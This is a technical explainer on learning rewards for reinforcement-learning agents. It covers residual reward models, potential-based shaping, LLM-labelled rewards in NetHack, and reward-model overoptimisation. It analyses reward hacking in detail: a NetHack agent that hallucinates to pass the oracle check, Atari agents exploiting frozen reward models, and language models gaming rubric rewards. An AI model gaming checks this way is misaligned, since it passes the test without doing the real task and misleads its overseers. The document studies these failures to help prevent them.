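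Here r₀ is the prior and r′ is the correction, or residual. The Bradley-Terry formula uses their sum, so if the prior already predicts a preference, the label changes the residual very little. In a weighted mixture, by contrast, the reward model is trained without the environment reward, so it may reward behaviour that the environment reward already covers.

Cao and colleagues tested this mainly on simulated robots. Their priors were hand-written distances, code written by GPT-5, and rewards inferred from demonstrations. For a walking robot, GPT-5 correctly chose to reward speed, posture and height, but it added the three rewards together, so a robot could collect half the maximum reward by standing still at the right height. The residual has to correct such mistakes.

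On two of the tasks, agents trained on hand-written priors alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, while agents trained with the residual as well succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows how well agents learned to press a button when the training labels were unreliable. The first row comes from a different base algorithm and a shorter training run than the other two, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

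| Labels | No prior | Hand-written prior | GPT-5 prior | Prior from demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller chooses partly at random | 72% | 99% | 95% | 87% |
| 10% wrong | 16% | 99% | 91% | 47% |
| 15% wrong | 2% | 46% | 49% | 29% |

The prior made the agents much less sensitive to wrong labels, though this protection was largely gone when 15% of labels were wrong. After 800,000 steps of simulated training with the prior, a real robot arm picked up an object and moved it to a target in 95% of attempts, compared with none when trained without it.

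Agents reached 100% on a simulated task even when the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written prior. The residual network receives the prior as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. But the residual ranges only from −1 to 1, so it can reverse the order of two steps only if the prior scores them less than 2 points apart. The maze's environment reward scores the step that reaches the cheese 10 points above an ordinary step, so with that reward as the prior, the residual could never reverse their order.

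The designer would therefore have to rescale the environment reward first. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 10-point difference means odds of 22,000 to 1 that the labeller prefers the success. If the labeller prefers it only 95% of the time, the residual has to cancel about 7 of those points to fit the labels. Dividing the environment reward by 3.4 avoids this. *Residual Reward Models* also subtracts the prior's average in its main text, but only rescales in its appendix. Subtracting the average doesn't change the best behaviour in tasks with a fixed length, like the simulated ones in the study, but it could for a mouse whose episode ends when it eats.

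In most of these experiments, the labels came from a program with access to the true reward, so the corrections were usually right. Cao and colleagues tested human labels on one task and used a language model only to write priors. A residual trained on a language model's preferences would learn that model's biases as if they were corrections.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

All the methods so far can change which policy is best. That is dangerous if the environment reward is right and the agent only needs help finding it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal.

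Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping prevents this, because driving away then costs what driving towards the goal earned. Over a rollout of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel and the discounted additions come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

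If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every behaviour loses the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. The same argument applies to any later state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by Φ(s). Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus gives this guarantee.

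The requirement that the potential be zero when an episode ends is easy to overlook. Suppose a confused labeller gives lava a potential of 12 and the cheese a potential of 1, and reaching either ends the episode. Without the requirement, and ignoring the discount, dying in the lava is worth 12 points and eating the cheese 11. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that this happens because there is no next step to subtract the final potential. With both potentials set to zero, the lava is worth 0 and the cheese 10.

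If the potential must be zero at the end of every episode and only the goal gives a reward, all failed episodes from the same start have the same shaped return, however close they came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps nonzero potentials at the end to speed up learning, giving up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

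Shaping helps PPO by changing the critic's starting guess. With shaping, the critic's error becomes

$$\delta=r+\gamma\big[V(s')+\Phi(s')\big]-\big[V(s)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

which is the error PPO would calculate without shaping if someone added Φ to the critic's output. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved a similar result for algorithms that learn a value for each action. When an untrained critic predicts zero everywhere, a good potential gives the agent useful feedback from the first step. But once the critic has learned to predict the shaped returns, its output has fallen by exactly Φ, and the shaping no longer affects the updates. Shaping therefore speeds up learning only while the critic is wrong.

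A designer can't simply turn any learned reward into a potential, because the reward scores a step and a potential scores a state. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), one published method was claimed to convert any reward into a potential-based one, but later work showed that it could change which policy is best.

### A language model's score as the potential

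In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026), Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba proposed using a language model's scores as the potential. The language model breaks the task into subgoals, such as picking up a key, and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to the current one. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant *c*. Hounwanou and colleagues conclude that the scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing which policy is best.

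This was checked on a problem with three states. Moving forward twice reaches the last state and earns 1 point. The alternative action costs 0.1 and returns the agent to the start. With γ at 0.9, going straight to the end is worth 0.90. Moving forward was always the best policy under four sets of potentials, some of them very misleading, although its value changed (0.90, 0.71, 1.40 and −5.05).

The second figure shows a gap in the check. Every state in that test had a potential of 1, and the reported 0.71 equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the program kept a potential of 1 at the end. Setting that last potential to zero would have given 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Keeping it was harmless here because there was only one ending and its potential was not too low. With a potential of −2 at the end, going straight there would be worth −0.72, while moving back and forth between the first two states forever would be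 worth −0.47, leaving out the starting potential that both share. Scores between 0 and 1 can't produce a potential of −2, but they can still break the guarantee in a task with several endings. The proof assumes that episodes never end, while the published algorithm stops at the end of an episode and doesn't set the last potential to zero.

A more serious problem arises when the subgoal changes. The algorithm calculates the shaping for a step using the old subgoal in both terms:

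$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1},g_t)-\Phi(s_t,g_t)$$

If the agent completes the subgoal on this step, the next step subtracts Φ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}), which uses the new subgoal. This generally isn't the amount the algorithm just added, so the sum doesn't cancel. Each change leaves behind

$$\gamma^{t+1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1},g_t)-\Phi(s_{t+1},g_{t+1})\big]$$

Suppose the language model wrongly lists the upper right corner as the first subgoal and the cheese as the second, and *c* is 5. When the mouse reaches the corner, its score for the first subgoal is 1 and its score for the second is 0.2. Ignoring the discount, the change of subgoal leaves it with a bonus of 5 − 1 = 4 points. A mouse that goes straight to the cheese never completes the first subgoal and gets no such bonus. A ten-step detour loses only about 0.1 points, so the shaping makes the unwanted visit to the corner the mouse's best choice, even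 if the potential is zero at the start and at the end.

The fix is to evaluate the next state's potential with the new subgoal, which makes the shaping term γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, g_t). Each step then subtracts the potential that the previous step added. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this by making the potential depend on the history of visited states and updating that history before scoring the next state.

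Poor plans are common enough for this to matter. When Hounwanou and colleagues asked the language model Qwen-2.5 14B to plan 20 grid-world tasks, its plans averaged eight subgoals, about five of which matched nothing in the reference plans. There is also no evidence yet that the model's scores speed up learning. Hounwanou and colleagues turned off the reward shaping in their only training experiment because querying the model about twice per step would have taken weeks on their hardware.

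A small reward model would make this practical. Some labellers compare single images by how close each one is to the goal, and a network trained on those preferences already scores each state. Using that score directly as a reward can be harmful. If a square beside the cheese scores 0.9, a mouse that waits there for 100 steps earns about 86 points. If the score is used as a potential instead, the mouse gets about 0.9 points on arrival and a tiny penalty for each step it waits.

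### The cost of the guarantee

Shaping can't change the best policy, whether the labeller is right or wrong, so it can't correct a wrong environment reward. Suppose GPT-4o mini recognised every death in the cat game, and the designer gave every state with a dead cat a potential of −100. The robot would lose about 100 points when it hit the cat but regain them by the time it reached the fruit, because the potential has to return to zero at the end of the episode. Driving over the cat would still be the best policy whenever it was the fastest route.

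The same applies to the corner-seeking mouse. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, going to the corner and going to the cheese are both optimal, and shaping leaves both optimal. If the cheese is sometimes nearby instead, a ten-step detour through the corner loses the mouse about 0.1 points. Shaping can help the mouse learn about this loss sooner, but it can't make the loss larger, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount.

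A different formula can't avoid the dilemma, because any change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies can't correct them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues describe all such changes. In a particular environment, these include more than potential-based shaping. For example, a designer can lower the reward for an action that is already suboptimal.

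Fading the bonus out during training has the same limitation. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes an algorithm that reduces the bonus until only the environment reward is left. This makes sense if the learned reward is meant to speed up learning. In the cat game, the robot would end up with the original reward and again have a reason to take the shorter route, though it might keep some learned habits.

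If the environment reward describes the task correctly but leaves something out, the designer can limit how much the learned reward can add over a whole episode. If its discounted total always lies between 0 and *B*, it can never make the agent prefer a behaviour whose environment return is more than *B* lower. With *B* at 1, a mouse 20 steps from the cheese could take a detour of about 100 steps to earn more learned reward, but it would never get a higher combined reward by giving up the cheese. The limit has to apply to the total, because even a reward of at most 0.01 per step could add up to almost 4 points in a 500-step episode.

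## NetHack: two rewards that misfire together

Motif, Klissarov and colleagues' method for the dungeon game NetHack, adds a learned reward to the environment reward. It doesn't use potential-based shaping or cap the total learned reward, so the policy that maximises the sum can differ from the one that maximises the environment reward. On several tasks, agents trained on both rewards did better than agents trained on either alone. On one task, an agent trained on both learned to pass the game's success check without doing what the task was meant to require.

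### From game messages to a reward

NetHack prints a short message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues treated these messages as captions of what had just happened. To collect them, they trained agents to maximise the game score in ten separate runs of a billion steps each, saving 100 episodes every 100 million steps. This gave them about 10 million observations, from which they drew 500,000 pairs.

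The labeller, Meta's language model Llama 2 70B, saw only the two messages. The prompt asked it to recall what it knew about NetHack, analyse both messages, and name the better one or neither. One sentence told it to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 90% of the time. If the program couldn't find a verdict in the reply, it asked once more, and dropped the pair if that failed too. When the two messages were identical, as in roughly 5% to 10% of pairs, it recorded a tie without asking.

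The reward model is a small convolutional network that reads a message one character at a time. The researchers fitted it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each side of a comparison is a single message, so there is no total to divide between steps. The researchers then processed the scores in three ways. They subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation. They set every score below the median to zero, because they expected a lot of noise in an imperfect labeller's preferences. Finally, they divided by the cube of N, the number of times the message had appeared in the current episode. If *s* is the normalised score and *m* the median, the learned reward is

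$$\hat r=\begin{cases}s/N^3 & \text{if } s\ge m\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

PPO then trained a new agent from scratch, so there was no old critic to give it wrong value estimates. The reward model didn't change during training. The learned reward had a weight of 0.1, as did the environment reward when it was the game score. On the other tasks, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a particular goal and nothing before that, and the environment reward had a weight of 10.

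### Results with each reward

On the score task, Klissarov and colleagues trained ten agents for each choice of reward. Agents that never received the game score as a reward scored higher than agents trained on it alone, and agents trained on both rewards scored highest.

| Reward used | What the agent does | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Game score only | Hurries down the dungeon, often too weak for the monsters there | Lowest |
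| Learned reward only | Kills more monsters, gains more experience and lives longest | Higher |
| Both | Uses its better combat skills to go deeper, at the cost of a shorter life | Highest |

An agent trained only on the learned reward can get a higher score than one trained on the score itself, because PPO trained on the score finds a greedy policy instead of the best one. The greedy policy collects the points for new levels and nearby gold and then dies. The learned reward also gives credit for steps that lead to points later, such as opening a door or finding a hidden passage, so the agent doesn't have to discover their value by trial and error.

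To test whether the gains came simply from rewarding the agent for seeing messages, the researchers gave every message the same reward of 1 and kept the rest of the method. They also tried three established methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. None of these made meaningful progress on the oracle task, where the agent has to find a character who lives more than five levels down, while Motif with both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time. The maze study had no comparable control, so Motif gives much better evidence that the content of the labels matters.

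The learned reward also helped on tasks where the agent had to reach the third or fourth level. Agents trained on the environment reward alone never succeeded, while Motif made significant progress with the learned reward alone and more with both rewards. On the easiest task, reaching the second level, Motif learned faster than a method that rewards novelty but finished with a lower success rate.

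The score results need some caution. The labeller's prompt mentioned the score and the messages came from agents trained on it, so the learned reward was partly a better-spaced version of the score. A high score is also a poor sign of good play. *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same group, points out that an agent can score very highly by staying on the early levels and killing weak monsters. In its tests, agents trained to maximise the score rarely reached important places in the dungeon or traded with shopkeepers.

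The two rewards also led agents to treat the player's pet differently. The game gives points for killing the pet, and a living pet can kill monsters that would have earned the agent points. Agents trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of episodes, compared with 33.4% for agents trained on the learned reward alone, though the latter figure varied by about 25 percentage points. The reward model gave some of its lowest scores to messages about kicking a kitten, but the threshold turned those scores into zeros. Agents trained on the learned reward therefore probably killed the pet less often because they had little to gain from it, not because they had learned to avoid a penalty.

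### When the score drowns the learned reward

Klissarov and colleagues then kept the weight of the learned reward at 0.1 and varied the weight of the game score. The agents scored highest when the two weights were similar. As the weight of the game score grew, their performance tended to fall until they did no better than agents trained on the game score alone.

If PPO always found the best policy, giving the score more weight could never lower the score. The decline therefore comes from how the agent learns. With a large weight on the score, the immediate points for going downstairs outweigh the learned reward for surviving and exploring, and the agent falls back to the greedy policy. A designer who cares only about the environment reward may still do better by giving it less weight in training.

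The score is in game points and the learned reward is in standard deviations, so the best ratio in NetHack is weak evidence about the best ratio elsewhere.

### Why repeated messages need a discount

Dividing by the cube of the count N limits what the agent can earn from repeating an event. A message worth 1 point the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. However often it appears, the total stays below about 1.2 points. Without the division, 1,000 repeats would earn 1,000 points.

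When Klissarov and colleagues removed the counts, the agents got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 preferred messages about interacting with armour and weapons, because a player who finds good equipment usually puts it on. But in that version of the game, the agent had no action for using those objects. It kept approaching them and collected the reward each time. The preference suited a human player but not this agent, because Llama 2 had no information about which actions the agent could take.

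*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this kind of failure in a toy problem where the agent moves through three states in a cycle. The first state is worth 0 points, the second −1, and the third, which is the goal, M. Suppose M is 100 and the agent leaves the first state on only 1% of its attempts. The best policy keeps moving and earns an average of 0.97 points per step. Now suppose a learned reward is correct except that it gives the second state +1, because that state is a step towards the goal. Under the learned reward, staying in the second state forever earns 1 point per step, slightly more than the 0.99 average for continuing to cycle. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step.

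In this toy problem, the learned reward causes the failure without any contribution from an environment reward. The loops in NetHack are similar, and the counts prevent them by ensuring that the intermediate step stops giving reward.

Later experiments support the use of counts. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler reward based on how closely the words in a message matched a description of the goal. This reward worked well with the same division by N³, but without the division, agents had a success rate of zero on all three tasks tested. The *MaestroMotif* study counted messages over only the last 20 steps, which is easier to apply in other environments. This still discourages rapid repetition, but an agent that triggers the same message once every 21 steps could collect the full reward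 each time.

### Steering the agent through the prompt

The labeller follows written instructions, so a designer can change the learned reward by editing a sentence. Klissarov and colleagues removed the sentence about score, monsters, gold and stairs and found that the agents still played well, so Llama 2 could infer sensible aims from its knowledge of the game. They then added instructions to favour one kind of behaviour and avoid others. The table compares the resulting agents with agents trained without these added instructions, using five runs each.

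| Instruction to prefer | Change in the intended behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Going down the dungeon | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fighting monsters | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The instruction to go down had a much smaller effect, probably because the messages rarely show how deep the agent is. Gold and combat have their own messages, but the messages that gained most from the instruction to descend included "The door resists!" and "You swap places with your little dog." In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov and colleagues found that messages alone gave too little context for such specific preferences. They added the agent's dungeon level and experience level, and how these had changed over the last 100 steps. Removing these statistics cut their system's performance to almost 30% of its usual level.

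An instruction can also have unintended effects. With the instruction to fight, the reward model gave a higher score to the game's prompt to confirm an attack on the little dog, the player's pet. Attacking the pet is combat, and the instruction didn't exclude it.

In the original experiments, agents reached the third level more often and succeeded at the oracle task much more consistently with labels from Llama 2 70B than with labels from the 13B or 7B version. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif from its published code with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8B and 70B versions on the score or oracle tasks, with five runs each. A small modern model is probably good enough to judge messages like these, although five runs could miss a modest difference.

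Motif's performance dropped only slightly when Klissarov and colleagues cut its data to about 100,000 labeled pairs by removing the highest-scoring episodes, or both the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Performance collapsed when only a few tens of thousands of pairs were left.

### Finding the oracle without travelling to it

The 30% success rate on the oracle task looked like a breakthrough, because no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues watched the agent, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

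1. Survive on the first level, often for thousands of steps, until a yellow mold appears. This is a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. Kill the yellow mold.
3. Eat its corpse, which makes the agent hallucinate. Other monsters now appear on the screen as random creatures from elsewhere in the game.
4. Find another monster and stay near it without attacking, even if it attacks first.
5. Survive until the monster happens to look like the oracle.

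The program that runs the task checks whether a nearby character appears to be the oracle, so it records a success and gives the agent 50 points.

The environment reward alone didn't produce this behaviour, although it would have given the same 50 points for it. An agent that starts with random actions is very unlikely to complete all five steps by chance, so it has no reward to learn from.

The agent got most of the missing skills from the learned reward, which favoured killing monsters and behaviour that kept the agent alive. The highest-scoring messages included questions asking whether to eat a corpse on the floor, so the reward may also have encouraged the agent to try eating what it killed. But it gave the agent no reason to stand peacefully beside a monster while hallucinating, because killing the monster would usually have brought more reward.

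The agent must therefore have learned the last steps from the environment reward. Finding the oracle added 50 × 10 = 500 points to the summed reward, while a new message one standard deviation above average added 0.1. Even a 1% chance of seeing the oracle was worth 5 points, as much as 50 such messages. Discounting reduces the value of the 500 points when they are thousands of steps away, but a hallucinating agent may be only a few steps from them. Once the agent had found the trick by chance a few times, the learned reward was far too small to stop it from using the trick again.

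### What a reworded prompt changed

Klissarov and colleagues repeated the task with a prompt that meant nearly the same thing. They asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty and choose the text more likely to show improvement towards the goal, and they called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions". The environment reward, including its faulty check, stayed the same. This time, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real oracle.

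The reworded prompt probably changed the scores of some messages enough that the agent explored downwards before it discovered the trick. The same rewording made no significant difference on the score task. Many kinds of play raise the score, so a slightly different reward leads to roughly the same result. The oracle task has two very different solutions, and a small change early in training can decide which one the agent finds first.

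That makes prompt wording a poor safeguard. The new prompt didn't mention hallucination, and the trick still earned 50 points. The designer could not have told from reading the two prompts which would lead to the intended behaviour. With only one alternative wording, it is also hard to tell whether the wording itself mattered or whether any small change to the reward model could have had the same effect.

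The researchers also closed the loophole directly with a version of the task called oracle-sober, in which the agent succeeds only if it stands beside the oracle while not hallucinating. Motif with both rewards could still solve this task, though less often. With the learned reward alone, Motif did only slightly better than the other methods. So the two rewards can work together as intended on this task if the success check is right.

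### Whether the combination or the check was at fault

Klissarov and colleagues call the failure "misalignment by composition", meaning that an agent behaves acceptably when it trains on either of two rewards alone, but not when it trains on their sum. They suggest the same could happen in other systems, such as chatbots.

The description fits the observations but doesn't explain why the environment reward looked safe by itself. The agent trained only on that reward never found the oracle by any route, so it didn't cheat only because it wasn't skilled enough. The agent that used the trick got the full 50 points for a hallucination, which points to a wrong reward rather than goal misgeneralisation. On this view, the success check was at fault, and the learned reward made the agent capable enough to exploit it.

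A combination can also fail when neither reward has a loophole of this kind. Suppose an agent has three possible behaviours with these returns:

| Behaviour | Environment reward | Learned reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 |

An agent trained on the environment reward should choose A, and one trained on the learned reward should choose B, however capable they are. C scores highest only when the two rewards are added. If A and B are harmless and C is harmful, the harm comes from combining the rewards, and making the agent more skilled on either reward alone would never reveal it. The hallucination trick is different because it already earns the maximum environment reward.

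Still, a more capable agent trained only on the environment reward wouldn't necessarily use the trick. The trick requires waiting for a yellow mold, sometimes for thousands of steps, and then surviving beside another monster. An expert might reach the real oracle sooner and more reliably, and discounting would then favour doing so. The trick may be most attractive to an agent that can survive on the first level but not on the sixth. In that case, the learned reward matters because it brought the agent to that level of skill.

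The experiments with the reworded prompt and the corrected check don't settle the question. The corrected check shows that the trick depended on the loophole, but the reworded prompt shows that the loophole didn't make the trick inevitable, even when the agent was trained on both rewards. The failure needed both a faulty check and a learned reward that led the agent to the loophole.

A more direct test would be to train an agent on the learned reward until it could survive and fight, then resume PPO on the environment reward alone. If the agent still learned to hallucinate the oracle, the failure wouldn't require adding the two rewards together. To make this easier, the designer could start some episodes with the agent already hallucinating near a monster. An agent that learned to stay peaceful there would be responding only to the 50 points.

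The designer could also take the agent that already uses the trick and reduce the weight of the learned reward to zero. If the agent still used the trick after long further training, the environment reward would be enough to sustain it. If the agent gave up the trick for the real oracle while keeping its skills, that would point to the combination of rewards as the cause. A simpler test, which needs no training, is to record the trick and a successful journey to the oracle, then calculate the discounted return of each under the two rewards separately. If the trick has the higher return on the environment reward alone, the check that grants that reward is at fault. If it has the higher return only when the two rewards are added, the combination is also at fault.

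Either way, an agent may behave well on each reward separately only because it lacks the skill to find a loophole, so testing the rewards separately can't show that their sum is safe. Designers also have to watch what the agent trained on the sum does, because they can't tell from a 30% success rate whether it found the oracle or hallucinated it.

### The oracle task in later work

Zheng and colleagues reproduced the general pattern on NetHack. Agents trained only on the environment reward failed completely at the oracle task and at reaching the third or fourth level, while Motif and related methods made progress. Zheng and colleagues mention that agents can cheat on the oracle task, but they keep it as a difficult test with a rare reward. Their success rates therefore measure how often agents satisfy the faulty check, not how many travelled to the oracle.

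*MaestroMotif* replaced the task with reaching Delphi, the oracle's level, which appears between the fifth and ninth levels. Klissarov and colleagues chose it because players have to pass through Delphi to win the game but don't have to meet the oracle. The change also removes this loophole, because hallucinating changes how monsters look but doesn't move the agent to another level.

Motif reached Delphi in 2% of episodes. An agent trained with PPO on the task reward and the game score never reached it. The 2% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because this version of Motif used only a learned reward with a prompt written for the task. It does suggest that a single learned reward was far from enough. Giving Motif all the extra knowledge used in the new system didn't help, and its success rate was 1.7%.

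The new system, MaestroMotif, reached Delphi in 29% of episodes. It splits the game into five skills, including exploring a level, going down and going up, and trains each one on its own learned reward. A language model writes a program that selects which skill to use at each point. Training uses no environment reward, so there is no need to weight one against the learned rewards. This avoids the combination of rewards that failed on the oracle task, but the study didn't test whether that combination or the faulty check caused the failure.

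## Keeping the reward accurate as the agent changes

Motif and the maze study froze their reward models while PPO trained the agent. A frozen reward model is reliable mainly for behaviour that resembles the rollouts it learned from. PPO moves the agent towards whatever gets a high learned reward, including behaviour that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. If no labelled pair contained that behaviour, further PPO training with the same reward model makes the agent better at exploiting the mistake.

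### Selecting for error

Suppose ten of the routes a mouse can take reach the cheese and are worth 1 point, and the rest are worth 0. The reward model's score for each route is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. Given one success and one failure, it ranks the success higher 88% of the time, which would be a respectable validation accuracy. But an agent that takes the highest-scoring route also selects for a large positive error, so it is more likely to choose a failure when there are more failing routes.

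| Failed routes available | Chance that the highest-scoring route is a failure |
|---|---|
| 90 | 15% |
| 990 | 53% |
| 9,990 | 84% |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. PPO doesn't search every route, and similar routes tend to share their errors, so a real agent has fewer independent chances to find a mistake. But real errors are usually larger in states that no labelled rollout visited.

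An error that is the same for every outcome does no harm here, because the same route still gets the highest reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about choosing the best of several answers from a language model. Errors matter when they favour particular behaviour.

Over-optimisation begins when further gains in learned reward make true performance worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once someone optimises for it. The usual account is that true performance rises and then falls, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work that also found steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

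### What happened to frozen reward models

The problem showed up in the first large experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, their agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) froze the reward model from a successful run of each of nine games and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents didn't do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, and the learned reward climbed while the game score plummeted. The new agents had found loopholes that the labels didn't cover. Wrong labels probably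 weren't the cause, because most of the study's labels came from a program that knew the game score.

Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. When labelling continued during training, the labeller could mark an exploit as bad once the agent used it often. Even then, performance sometimes dropped temporarily as the learned reward rose, especially with noisy labels.

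Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning roughly follows

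$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model's size and data. The gold score peaks when ln *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value when ln *d* = α/β. If α is three times β, for instance, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 55, and the whole gain would be gone at about 403 if the formula held that far. Larger policies over-optimised about as much as smaller ones. A KL penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given distance, so it mainly limits how far the policy goes.

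Recent language models show the same pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded models for meeting lists of written criteria. On medical questions, a separate gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to roughly 28% while the score on the training criteria kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to favour answers with apologies, and the policy kept producing apologies until training collapsed.

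Recent evidence from agents that act in an environment is scarcer. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) fitted a reward model to early experience, then froze it while the policy and critic continued training on its rewards. This was enough where the early data already captured the true reward. In the Absent Supervisor test environment, where the early data did not, the agent hacked the reward and its performance collapsed.

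That experiment also shows when updating is dangerous. Its reward model was trained on the reward the agent observed, which contained the loophole, so updating it without filtering new experience would have taught it to reward the hack. New labels help only if their source marks the hack as bad.

If L is the reward that would perfectly reproduce the labeller's preferences, and R* is the reward the designer really wants, the error in the learned reward has two parts:

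$$\hat r-R^*=(\hat r-L)+(L-R^*)$$

More labels from the same language model reduce the reward model's error in predicting that labeller's preferences, but they can't correct the labeller's own mistakes. A better reward model may even let the agent exploit those mistakes more efficiently. Ibarz and colleagues saw this with human labellers, who preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. The resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour instead of encouraging exploration.

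### Labelling while the agent trains

ONI, the system Zheng and colleagues built for NetHack, labels new behaviour throughout training. It runs 480 copies of the game at up to about 32,000 steps per second while PPO updates the policy. Llama 3.1 8B labels the game's messages on a separate machine as fast as it can, and neither process waits for the other. With labelling and a reward model added, the system ran at about 80% to 95% of its original speed.

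Over 2 billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, the language model labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the agent's observations. At that rate, labelling every step would have taken about five and a half years.

With such a large backlog, the order of labelling matters. ONI always labels the newest message first, which keeps the labels close to the agent's current behaviour but means it may never reach some older messages. If every step produced a new message and the system labelled the oldest first, after ten hours it would still be labelling roughly the first 15 seconds of play. Zheng and colleagues chose the newest-first rule for simplicity and suggest selecting messages by uncertainty as future work.

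Until 25,000 labels have been collected, the reward model gets only a few updates each time new labels arrive, to avoid overfitting the early ones. After that, it trains continuously.

ONI can turn the labels into a reward in three ways:

| Version | Question to the language model | Reward for a message |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Is this message helpful? | The stored answer, 1 or 0, and 0 if there is no answer yet |
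| Classification | Is this message helpful? | 1 if a network predicts "helpful", otherwise 0 |
| Ranking | Which of these two messages is better? | A Bradley-Terry score, or 0 if the score is below average |

All three divide the reward by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, as Motif does.

The ranking version also needs to keep its scores on a stable scale. Motif calculated their mean and standard deviation once, from a fixed dataset, while ONI uses running values from the agent's experience. With running values, a message's reward can change even if the reward model doesn't. Suppose a message scores 1.0 when the running mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so its reward is 1. If the agent improves and the mean rises to 1.2, the same message gets no reward.

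Zheng and colleagues trained each version five times on four tasks. Classification matched Motif on all but the oracle task, where classification had a lower success rate. That difference is hard to interpret because a hallucinated oracle also counts as success. Lookup was often close to classification, though consistently a little worse. Ranking had no significant advantage over classification. Without environment reward, classification beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

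Lookup worked well because useful messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur often early in the game. When the researchers kept only 1% of the labels, lookup performed much worse, while classification did about as well as before. Giving the labeller more computing power produced many more labels but did not significantly improve performance, so much of the extra labelling was redundant.

However, the agent failed to learn when Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate messages in one test of the ranking version. They stored each distinct message once and drew pairs from the resulting list of about 70,000, so the blank message, which appears on most NetHack screens, would be in only about one pair in 35,000. They suspect that the reward model needed more comparisons of such common messages. The running mean may have made the problem worse, because the blank message largely determines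 it. If the reward model scores that message too high, many useful messages fall below the mean and receive no reward.

ONI gives good evidence that labels collected during training can replace a dataset collected beforehand. This is an advantage because Motif's dataset came from agents trained on the game score, and a designer may not have such a score. But ONI doesn't show that updating the reward model prevented over-optimisation, since Motif did at least as well on the four tasks with a frozen one. Motif's reward model may have stayed accurate because it read only short messages and its dataset covered both weak and skilled play. A reward model that scores images or whole rollouts will receive more inputs unlike its training data.

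### What updating costs

Each update of the reward model causes the same problems as switching to a new reward, such as an outdated critic, but on a smaller scale. Even an update that adds only 0.02 to the reward at every step raises the return of a 500-step maze episode by about 7.9 points with a discount factor of 0.999, almost as much as the cheese is worth. An update can also shift the balance between the reward model's output and the environment reward.

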